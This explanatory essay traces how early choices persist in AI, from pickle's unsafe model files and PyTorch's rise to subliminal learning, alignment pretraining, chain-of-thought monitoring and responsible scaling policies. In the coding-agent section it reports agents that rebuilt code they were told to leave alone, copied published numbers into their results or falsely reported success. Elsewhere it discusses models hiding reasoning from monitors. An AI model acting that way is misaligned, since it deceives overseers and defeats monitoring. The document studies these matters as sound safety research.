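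A better format would not have solved the whole problem either. A safetensors file holds only weights, so the user has to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else, and that code can be malicious too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in tools that advertised secure sharing of complete models. All six let an attacker run code, even though the tools used formats that are supposed to contain only data.

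The delay happened because few people yet loaded models from strangers, so there seemed to be no reason to care about the danger. Collingridge's dilemma does not explain it, since people knew about the danger while it was still easy to control. Ord's nearsightedness was no great obstacle either, because attackers later used the same weakness that existed in 2011. One PyTorch developer with a few weeks to spare in 2017 could probably have achieved more than several teams did after 2022.

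The value of an earlier fix depends on the harm it would have prevented, and there is little evidence of how large that harm is. Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control, but they haven't estimated the total damage. Other people eventually built a safer file format and changed the default, so an early fix would mainly have brought the improvement forward by five to eight years and left fewer files in the old format. That would have been a good result for a few weeks' work, but a small one compared with preventing the loss of control of powerful AI.

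### Ideas that suit the available chips

Hardware can make an early choice harder to change than software does, because new chips take years and tens of millions of dollars to design. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software available at the time, whatever their merits.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the key ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. The networks became popular only after people found that graphics chips, designed for video games, did these multiplications well. Hooker contrasts a 2012 experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats with a study a year later that did the same task with two processor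 cores and four graphics chips.

The effect can also reach safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback could use the libraries and chips that everyone else was improving, which may be part of why it outlasted MIRI's project from the same year, but nobody can separate this advantage from the quality of the ideas.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies here too. To show that a worse idea won the lottery, someone would have to build the chips that a losing idea needed and find that it did better. Neural networks are a persuasive example because something close to this happened by accident. They also show that path dependence doesn't have to mean permanent lock-in, because an idea can lose for a generation and still come back.

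A chip can also be widely used even though little published research code is written for it. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that TPUs, Google's AI chips, made up 18.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Programmers commonly use TPUs through JAX, a Google library, but JAX accounted for only 4.2% of the framework-based code released with machine learning papers in 2024. A laboratory that has TPUs must often rewrite the code for a published method, including a safety method, before trying it.

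### How PyTorch overtook TensorFlow

A head start was not enough to keep TensorFlow ahead of PyTorch among researchers. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, before PyTorch existed, and it soon had the larger community. But Horace He found in *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019) that PyTorch had already become the majority choice in papers at the leading research conferences. In a 2024 survey of Python developers that Digregorio and colleagues cite, 60% used PyTorch and 48% used TensorFlow, with some using both. Hugging Face announced in *Transformers v5* that Transformers, its popular library of models, would drop TensorFlow support and concentrate on PyTorch.

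PyTorch was easier to use than TensorFlow. TensorFlow originally made programmers describe a whole calculation before running any of it, whereas PyTorch ran each line immediately, so mistakes were easier to find. But in Arthur's model, a better technology can lose, so ease of use cannot be the full explanation.

The model also assumes that each person chooses only once, but researchers start a new project every few months and can choose again each time. Both libraries used Python and ran on the same graphics chips, so researchers who switched kept most of their skills and all of their equipment, and they didn't need anyone's permission. New students had nothing to unlearn. When switching is this easy, the leading library can lose users at every new project, so a lead of 20, or even 20,000, is much less secure than in the model.

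Developers came to favor other frameworks over TensorFlow for new projects, but many old projects still depend on it, much as many still depend on pickle. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* that Google still has thousands of TensorFlow models that it wants to move to JAX. Converting them all by hand would take hundreds of years of expert engineers' time.

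A choice of tool seems most likely to last when people keep using what was made with it and many of them would have to switch together. An early safety decision about a shared file format therefore has a better chance of lasting than one about how a single laboratory writes its experiments, which the laboratory can change on its own when it starts a new one. Bad defaults last for the same reasons. Many researchers who switched to PyTorch because it was pleasant to use also adopted pickle, its unsafe default format for saving models.

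### Whether coding agents make switching cheap

All of these examples come from a time when people rewrote software by hand. AI agents can now do much of that work, and if they make switching easy enough, early choices should matter less.

In Arthur's model, a tool locks in when its lead equals the strength of a person's preference divided by the benefit of each fellow user. Suppose agents halve that benefit by making it matter less which tool other people's code was written for. Lock-in then takes a lead of 40 users instead of 20. Each early decision has less leverage, since one extra user raises a tool's chance of winning by 1.25 percentage points instead of 2.5. But more people can influence the outcome, because the contest stays open for an average of 1,600 users instead of 400.

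Hobbyists have long tried to recover the source code of old video games, which companies sell only as machine instructions that people can barely read. Such a project could take volunteers years. In October 2026, Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI was now doing this "brutally difficult" work with ease and that decomp.dev, a site for tracking the projects, was closing. McClure (2026) adds in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that moving games to new machines has also become much easier.

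This task suits AI agents unusually well because they can check their work against the finished game. The programmer Simon Willison relays one hobbyist's account of the method, which is to write C code, compile it with the original tools, and compare the result with the game's own instructions. If every instruction matches, the code is right. An agent can make thousands of attempts and check each one without asking anybody.

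Even here, the automatic check covers only part of what people want. The same hobbyist thinks good code should also look like something a developer of the time would plausibly have written, and matching instructions can't guarantee that. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* gives a flood of low-effort AI work as a reason for the site's closure. Volunteers still had to deal with the carelessly written code.

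Machine learning code seldom comes with tests that can check a rewritten version. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, collected 148 research projects and found author-written tests in only seven. They had an agent move ten of the projects from graphics chips to TPUs. Afterwards, eight either still supported the original paper's main claim or matched the original code where that code had failed to support the claim. The agent's work cost between $2 and $23 per project, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average.

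The errors the agent missed are more worrying. Of 70 attempts to run the converted code, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. In one case the agent reported success after moving a project to four chips, but a library had changed a step of the training calculation, and accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. In a safety test, an undetected change of that size could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a model is dangerous.

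Cai and colleagues gave agents a harder task. The agents had to rewrite 20 PyTorch projects in JAX, run them on TPUs and reproduce the published results without knowing which result the researchers would check. The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 15 projects. Across all seven, 44 of 140 attempts succeeded. Stronger models have come out since, and they would probably succeed more often.

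The way the agents failed may change more slowly. Across both rounds of the test, 102 results reached the target number, and AI judges rejected 56 of them. In 21 of those cases, the agent had broken a rule by rebuilding code it was supposed to leave alone. Other rejected results were misleading in more ordinary ways. One agent had written the published number into its results next to its own, and another had tested a model on its training data. Unlike the other agents, Claude Opus 5 ran the full experiment and compared the outcome with the published one before submitting its work. That care was expensive, at about $123 per success compared with under $5 for the cheapest agent, though both sums are small next to an engineer's wages.

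Nikolov and colleagues at Google estimate that, with experts checking the AI's work, converting two models in commercial use took about 2 hours of an expert's time instead of 16, and 5 hours instead of 32. At those rates, a job of 200 engineer-years would take 25 to 31. Two models are a small sample, and because many of the converted models were not yet in use, the estimate leaves out subtle errors that may appear later. On small open-source models, the gain was only 1.7-fold because a person still had to read what the AI had written.

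Rewriting a tool therefore now takes much less work than checking the result. Before agents, a team considering a switch worried mostly about the labour, but now it has to ask whether anyone can tell a faithful copy from a subtly wrong one. A laboratory that writes good tests and records reference results for its safety tools makes them easier to move later, whichever tools it chose. The early decision to do this gains leverage as agents improve, and it fits Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

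Agents also help less with changing choices that many people share. Google can convert its own TensorFlow models whenever it likes, but the pickle files on Hugging Face belong to thousands of publishers. An agent could convert most of those files, but the publishers would have to accept the new versions, and many keep the old file next to the new one so that older software still works. Rules that refer to a particular tool or measurement are even harder to change, because a legislature has to amend them.

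Easy switching may also create a new dependence. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that when AI agents produce a company's software, lock-in can move from the software to the models and tools used to produce it. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. If only one AI developer's agents have ever maintained a company's code, the company could change its libraries in a week and still find it hard to change its agents. Early choices about how developers train the models behind those agents, and the traits that later models pick up from earlier ones, would then last longer than early choices about libraries and file formats.

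## Training choices that pass from one model to the next

Developers replace their models often, but they usually use old models to help build new ones. Some of their choices for one model also affect the next through its pre-training text. People post conversations with chatbots and write articles and stories about AI, and developers later collect this text for pre-training.

A developer may also use an existing model to help train a new one, by having it write example answers or score the new model's answers during reinforcement learning. Distillation means training a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher.

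People also copy designs. A team building a chat assistant can borrow the format and character of an earlier one because users, data and tests already fit them. Researchers adopt popular libraries for much the same reason.

### The helpful, honest and harmless assistant

In December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a design for a chat assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details and points out when a request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and doesn't overstate its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice.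 The researchers chose these words partly because they were simple and memorable, and accepted that the three aims would sometimes conflict.

Language models at the time mostly continued whatever text they received. To get an assistant, the team put a prompt of about 4,600 words before each conversation, with 14 invented exchanges between a person and an AI. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning. It had no examples of the AI refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The team then trained a model to give the same answers without the prompt, which built the effects of the improvised text into the model's weights.

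Parts of the design are still in use. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept the definition. Researchers outside Anthropic were still testing models with an "HHH" prompt in 2026. The default instructions for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, include "You are a helpful assistant". OpenAI called its model "the assistant" in its published rules until October 2026. The current rules list honesty and minimising harm among five values.

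None of this proves that Alibaba or OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, because any company that sells a chatbot has obvious reasons to want it helpful, truthful and inoffensive. Askell and colleagues also explained that they could study a general assistant directly because capable general models had only just become available. Other developers would therefore soon have faced the same choice. As with RLHF, the design lasted, but the people who first wrote it down may deserve only a little of the credit for that. Anthropic has since moved from three words to a long constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue.

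### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A model can also pass on a trait that nobody chose to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the teacher's instruction. When the researchers asked the student about its favourite animal, it named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

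A simplified calculation shows why it matters that the student and teacher start from the same model. Suppose both start with weights *θ*, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change *Δ* to those weights. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *JΔ*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*, where *η* is a small positive number. The dot product of this movement and *Δ* is *η*|*JΔ*|², which cannot be negative. So imitating the teacher on number lists pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, including the part of the change that produces the love of wolves. If the student starts from different weights, the calculation no longer guarantees this.

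*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much of the starting model the teacher and student have to share. It used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

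| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same trained model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
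| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but transfer is much stronger with one. Among OLMo models, those with the same random initial weights transferred traits no better than unrelated models once their training data differed. Starting from the same trained model did help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of continuing number lists.

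Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights, and appeared only with LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small addition to the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it only with LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a model with just 160 million of them. The effect also depends on context. When Nief and colleagues removed the default Qwen instructions before testing the wolf-loving student, its rate dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%.

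Filtering the text may not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred just as often but had no other pattern, so a person reading the lists would have found nothing to remove. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, in models far smaller than those at the frontier. But transfer was strongest between models built from the same pretrained model, and developers often build several products this way and use one version to produce training data for another. This transfer matters more as models do more of the training, as when Claude post-trained a stronger Claude model. Moving to a newly pretrained model would weaken the transfer but might not end it.

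### What models learn from text about AI

Pre-training data contain a lot of material about AI, from research on deceptive systems to films about killer robots. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from this how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights that differed mainly in how much text about AI their training data contained.

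The baseline model learned from ordinary web text. For a second model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pre-training data. Two others learned from the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave the models thousands of dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it.

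| Training data | Misaligned choices, topics in the documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even on topics that none of the artificial documents had covered, and they helped more than removing existing text about AI did. A novelist who stops writing about rogue AI would therefore probably achieve far less than a developer who adds good examples to the training data.

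Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With the "HHH" prompt, the model trained earlier on good examples still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. But the model trained earlier on bad examples now did better than the baseline too. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. This makes it harder to predict how any particular text will affect a model, and even harder to say what people should publish about AI now.

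Good examples added late in training still gave most of the benefit. In a separate comparison after post-training, the model that received good examples throughout its training chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time. A model that received them only in the last 1% of pre-training, with about a tenth as many artificial documents, did so 15.2% of the time. A developer who forgot the examples at the start could therefore add them near the end, though the model would lose a few percentage points on tests of general ability.

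How long the benefit lasts is less clear. Tice and colleagues tested small models with two-option questions, and did not use the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning. They also found no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports a more direct failure. The researchers trained a larger model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about a charter it should follow. They then fine-tuned it on examples where following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same action, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. The earlier training could not make up for even small post-training errors of this kind. The model still stated the charter's motives when asked, so developers who only asked about its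 motives could miss the failure. Good pre-training text seems to give post-training a better starting point, but developers still have to get the post-training right for every model.

### Keeping written reasoning informative

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI system can read this text and flag plans to cheat or cause harm. Models caught misbehaving have written things as plain as "Let's hack". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to consider how their training choices affect the chain of thought.

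A model's written reasoning is informative partly because the model depends on it. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which do only a limited number of calculation steps before producing each token. To reason for longer, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them again. Developers have also mostly rewarded models for the final answer, which does not directly encourage reasoning that looks harmless.

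Korbak and colleagues identified several choices that could make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Rewarding only correct answers on a much larger scale could let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Grading the reasoning itself, for example by penalising talk of cheating, could teach a model to hide its plans instead of changing them. Training pressure on the final answers may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A new design that does more of its reasoning internally might not need to write any of it down. The researchers asked developers to measure how informative the reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when training or releasing a model. They did not ask developers to promise to keep the reasoning informative in every case, because grading it might sometimes improve alignment enough to justify making it less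 informative.

Whether acting early takes less effort depends on the choice. Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded takes little effort at any time, but someone has to check for it in every training run. OpenAI had adopted a rule against grading reasoning, but found that it had accidentally done so for some models. It judged that substantial harm was unlikely, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

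By contrast, a company loses almost nothing by refusing a design with hidden reasoning while no such design works well. Once one does, a company that refuses gives up speed or ability that its rivals can have. Developers could therefore have agreed to refuse such designs more easily in 2025, before any of them had much to lose by it. This is Collingridge's dilemma over one or two years, except that people had already described the danger clearly.

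By autumn 2026, the cost had probably risen. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its safety report described "a substantial decrease" in how informative the model's reasoning was compared with earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. News reports suggested that Astra passes information repeatedly through the same layers before writing, which would let it do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

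Other developers reported milder problems. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, though it said the reasoning was still legible and informative.

Companies have followed the request to publish measurements more than the request to preserve readable reasoning. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released many of OpenAI's tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of disclosure: outside access to the raw reasoning and details of the model's design, how readable the reasoning is, whether it reflects the actual computation, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as watching the actions. For each kind, at least one of the three companies had reported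 something, but no company had reported on all five. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew public criticism, including from a US senator, but this did not stop the company from releasing the model.

The post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now. If so, safety work that depends on readable reasoning is worth more now than in a year. But the decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that developers can train models to make their reasoning more informative, even after it has become less so. Its researchers don't yet know how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor. If they survive well, developers who didn't preserve readable reasoning in 2025, when it was cheaper, would have spent more money and had some months of weaker oversight, but they could still use reasoning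 to monitor their models.

### How often developers choose again

Developers can revise their training choices with each new model, and new models come out regularly. The first version of the disclosure audit, by Davies and Oliver Guest, used reports available in May 2026. By October, Davies and Bearman had to update it for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and several new Claude models. The effects of a post-training choice, good or bad, may not last long if developers post-train the next model differently.

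OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, shows what can change and what tends to stay. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the rules on style, whereas an earlier version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had whole sections on being approachable and on formatting. The new version also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

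The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The firmest prohibitions are unchanged, and the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, other developers and users is essentially the same. Users can now override a rule about controlling side effects, and sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious are gone. Mowshowitz objects to treating love of humanity as a matter of style. A new section covers supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown.

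Nothing technical prevented OpenAI from changing the prohibitions too, since an editor can rewrite a rule in minutes. So the surviving rules remained because people at the company still wanted them, or at least saw no reason to reopen them. Changing the models takes longer, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

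### What lasts without further effort

Choices, whether good or bad, are most likely to persist by default when nobody has to repeat them. The chat assistant format continues because everyone builds for it, and text about AI stays on the web for later developers to collect. Traits that pass from a teacher model to a student model may continue because nobody notices them, at least while a company keeps building on the same pretrained model.

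Developers have to make most deliberate safety choices again for each new model, so a person who wins one of these decisions for one model has not settled it for the next. Developers must add good examples to each new pretrained model, design post-training that doesn't undermine them, and make sure no training run grades the model's written reasoning. They also have to decide how much hidden reasoning to allow in each new design.

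Small differences in how reliably a company keeps a safety practice add up quickly over many models. Suppose a company releases twelve models, and each has a 90% chance of keeping a certain practice if the previous model kept it. The practice then has a 28% chance of lasting through all twelve. At 95% per model, that chance is 54%, and at 99% it is 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an early decision may gain much of its leverage from being made automatic. OpenAI, for example, set up a system to prevent a repeat of its accidental grading. An engineer who builds such a check into the training software may do more for the twelfth model than a senior researcher who argues successfully for the practice on the first.

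## Early safety standards and what later law took from them

A company can make a safety practice last by writing it into a policy, so that staff don't have to argue for it again with every model. A legislature can then turn the policy into law. One standard has gone through most of this process in public. It began in 2023 with a few people at a small non-profit, and by the end of 2025 versions of it were in a European code of practice and a Californian statute.

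### From a small non-profit to twelve companies

ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, proposed that each developer adopt a "responsible scaling policy". The policy would state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for the company's current protections, and what the company would do if a model reached them. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components: limits on capability, protections, tests that give early warning, readiness to pause if protections fall behind, and ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

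Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. The models of the time were at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training one, Anthropic had to secure its computers well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it had to have leading experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

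Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. If a model came close to the next level before the protections were ready, the company would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a few people could adopt and alter the standard.

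Those few people deserve only part of the credit for what followed. METR's proposal refers to statements about responsible scaling by a California state senator and the British technology secretary, and Anthropic cited government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States as a second inspiration. Some rule linking dangerous abilities to safeguards would probably have appeared within a year or two anyway. The early group had more influence over the form the rule took, a document that each company writes for itself.

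OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. Agreement among twenty companies and two host governments must have involved at least dozens of people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve of the twenty companies had published such a policy by December 2025. Of the other eight, six had published nothing similar, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

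The twelve companies did not all copy the same parts.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for changing the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

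Every company kept a way to change its policy, and Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development. The other eight had such conditions, but they were less firm than that number suggests. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

### What Europe and California kept

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, so it involved far more people than the original proposal did.

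Much of the code's safety chapter resembles the company policies. METR's comparison shows that signatories must define tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They also commit to safeguards that keep the risks "acceptable". The code keeps a version of the pause in Measure 4.2, which allows signatories to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. The company sets the criteria for that judgement but has to justify them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, describes the code as highly contested, non-binding and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

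California lawmakers first tried a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on transparency and reporting rather than direct mandates, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and it drew on a report by experts the governor had convened. It passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 59 to 7, according to PolicyRisk, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

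AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the company's own use of its models. In their findings, the legislators noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of these developers reported enough. This is the clearest evidence that the voluntary policies shaped the law, because the legislators gave them as a reason for passing it.

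The law does not require developers to pause. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

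In other respects SB 53 goes further than Anthropic's 2023 policy, from which it descends. That policy concerned disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The California law sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns.

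The duty to comply makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, but it may also discourage ambitious ones. If a company can be fined for breaking an ambitious promise but not for making a modest one, its lawyers have a reason to prefer the modest one.

### A number that outlived its first law

Lawmakers also needed a simple way to decide which models to cover, and several chose the amount of computation used in training. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

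If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a company with 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations.

California legislators reused the federal order's threshold of 10^26 operations. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 1047's definition combined that threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. SB 53, which became law eight months after the federal order was revoked, kept the threshold but replaced the training cost with the revenue test for its stricter duties.

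The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The hypothetical company with 30,000 chips would pass that threshold in less than ten days. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a developer at the frontier would pass the European threshold about 20 months before the American one.

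| Text | Operations | What crossing the line leads to | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 | Duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risks | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | Direct safety duties | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Published reports and, for large developers, a framework they must follow | In force |

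California's legislators copied the 10^26 threshold from the 2023 federal order but attached different requirements to it. The order required confidential reports, SB 1047 contained rules about how to build and release models, and SB 53 mostly requires public documents. Whoever chose 10^26 had a lasting influence on which companies these laws cover, but much less on what the companies have to do.

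The number probably lasted because it is convenient. A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed it, which is much harder with a threshold based on dangerous abilities. When another law uses the same figure, companies also don't have to learn a new definition. SB 53 encourages such copying by directing the state's Department of Technology to consider thresholds used elsewhere and to align with any federal definition where that suits the law's purposes.

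A fixed computation threshold can become stricter or looser without anyone amending it. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it, including some well behind the frontier. Better training methods can let a developer reach the same dangerous ability with less computation and stay below the threshold. California's legislators expected something like this and noted that smaller companies' models might need further legislation.

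California legislators also made the threshold harder to correct. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope as technology changed, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. Under the final law, the Department of Technology makes recommendations each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. An early threshold, good or bad, is therefore more likely to last in California than in Europe.

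### Whether the policies bound anyone

Most of the direct evidence on whether responsible scaling policies changed what companies did comes from Anthropic, which wrote the first one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) credited its policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate models that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025, at what it called "reasonable costs". Anthropic was judging its own work, and fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might have led it to build some of these safeguards anyway. Still, the safeguards exist, and some other companies have adopted similar classifiers.

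The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a clear line would persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A longer laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were already available. The designers in 2023 showed a milder form of the nearsightedness Ord describes, because they had identified a relevant danger but did not foresee how hard it would be to tell when a model posed it.

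Anthropic had also been loosening some details. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and stopped treating early signs of self-copying as an automatic trigger for stricter protections. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated level 3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it had found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests.

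In February 2026, version 3.0 removed Anthropic's central commitment, which was to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

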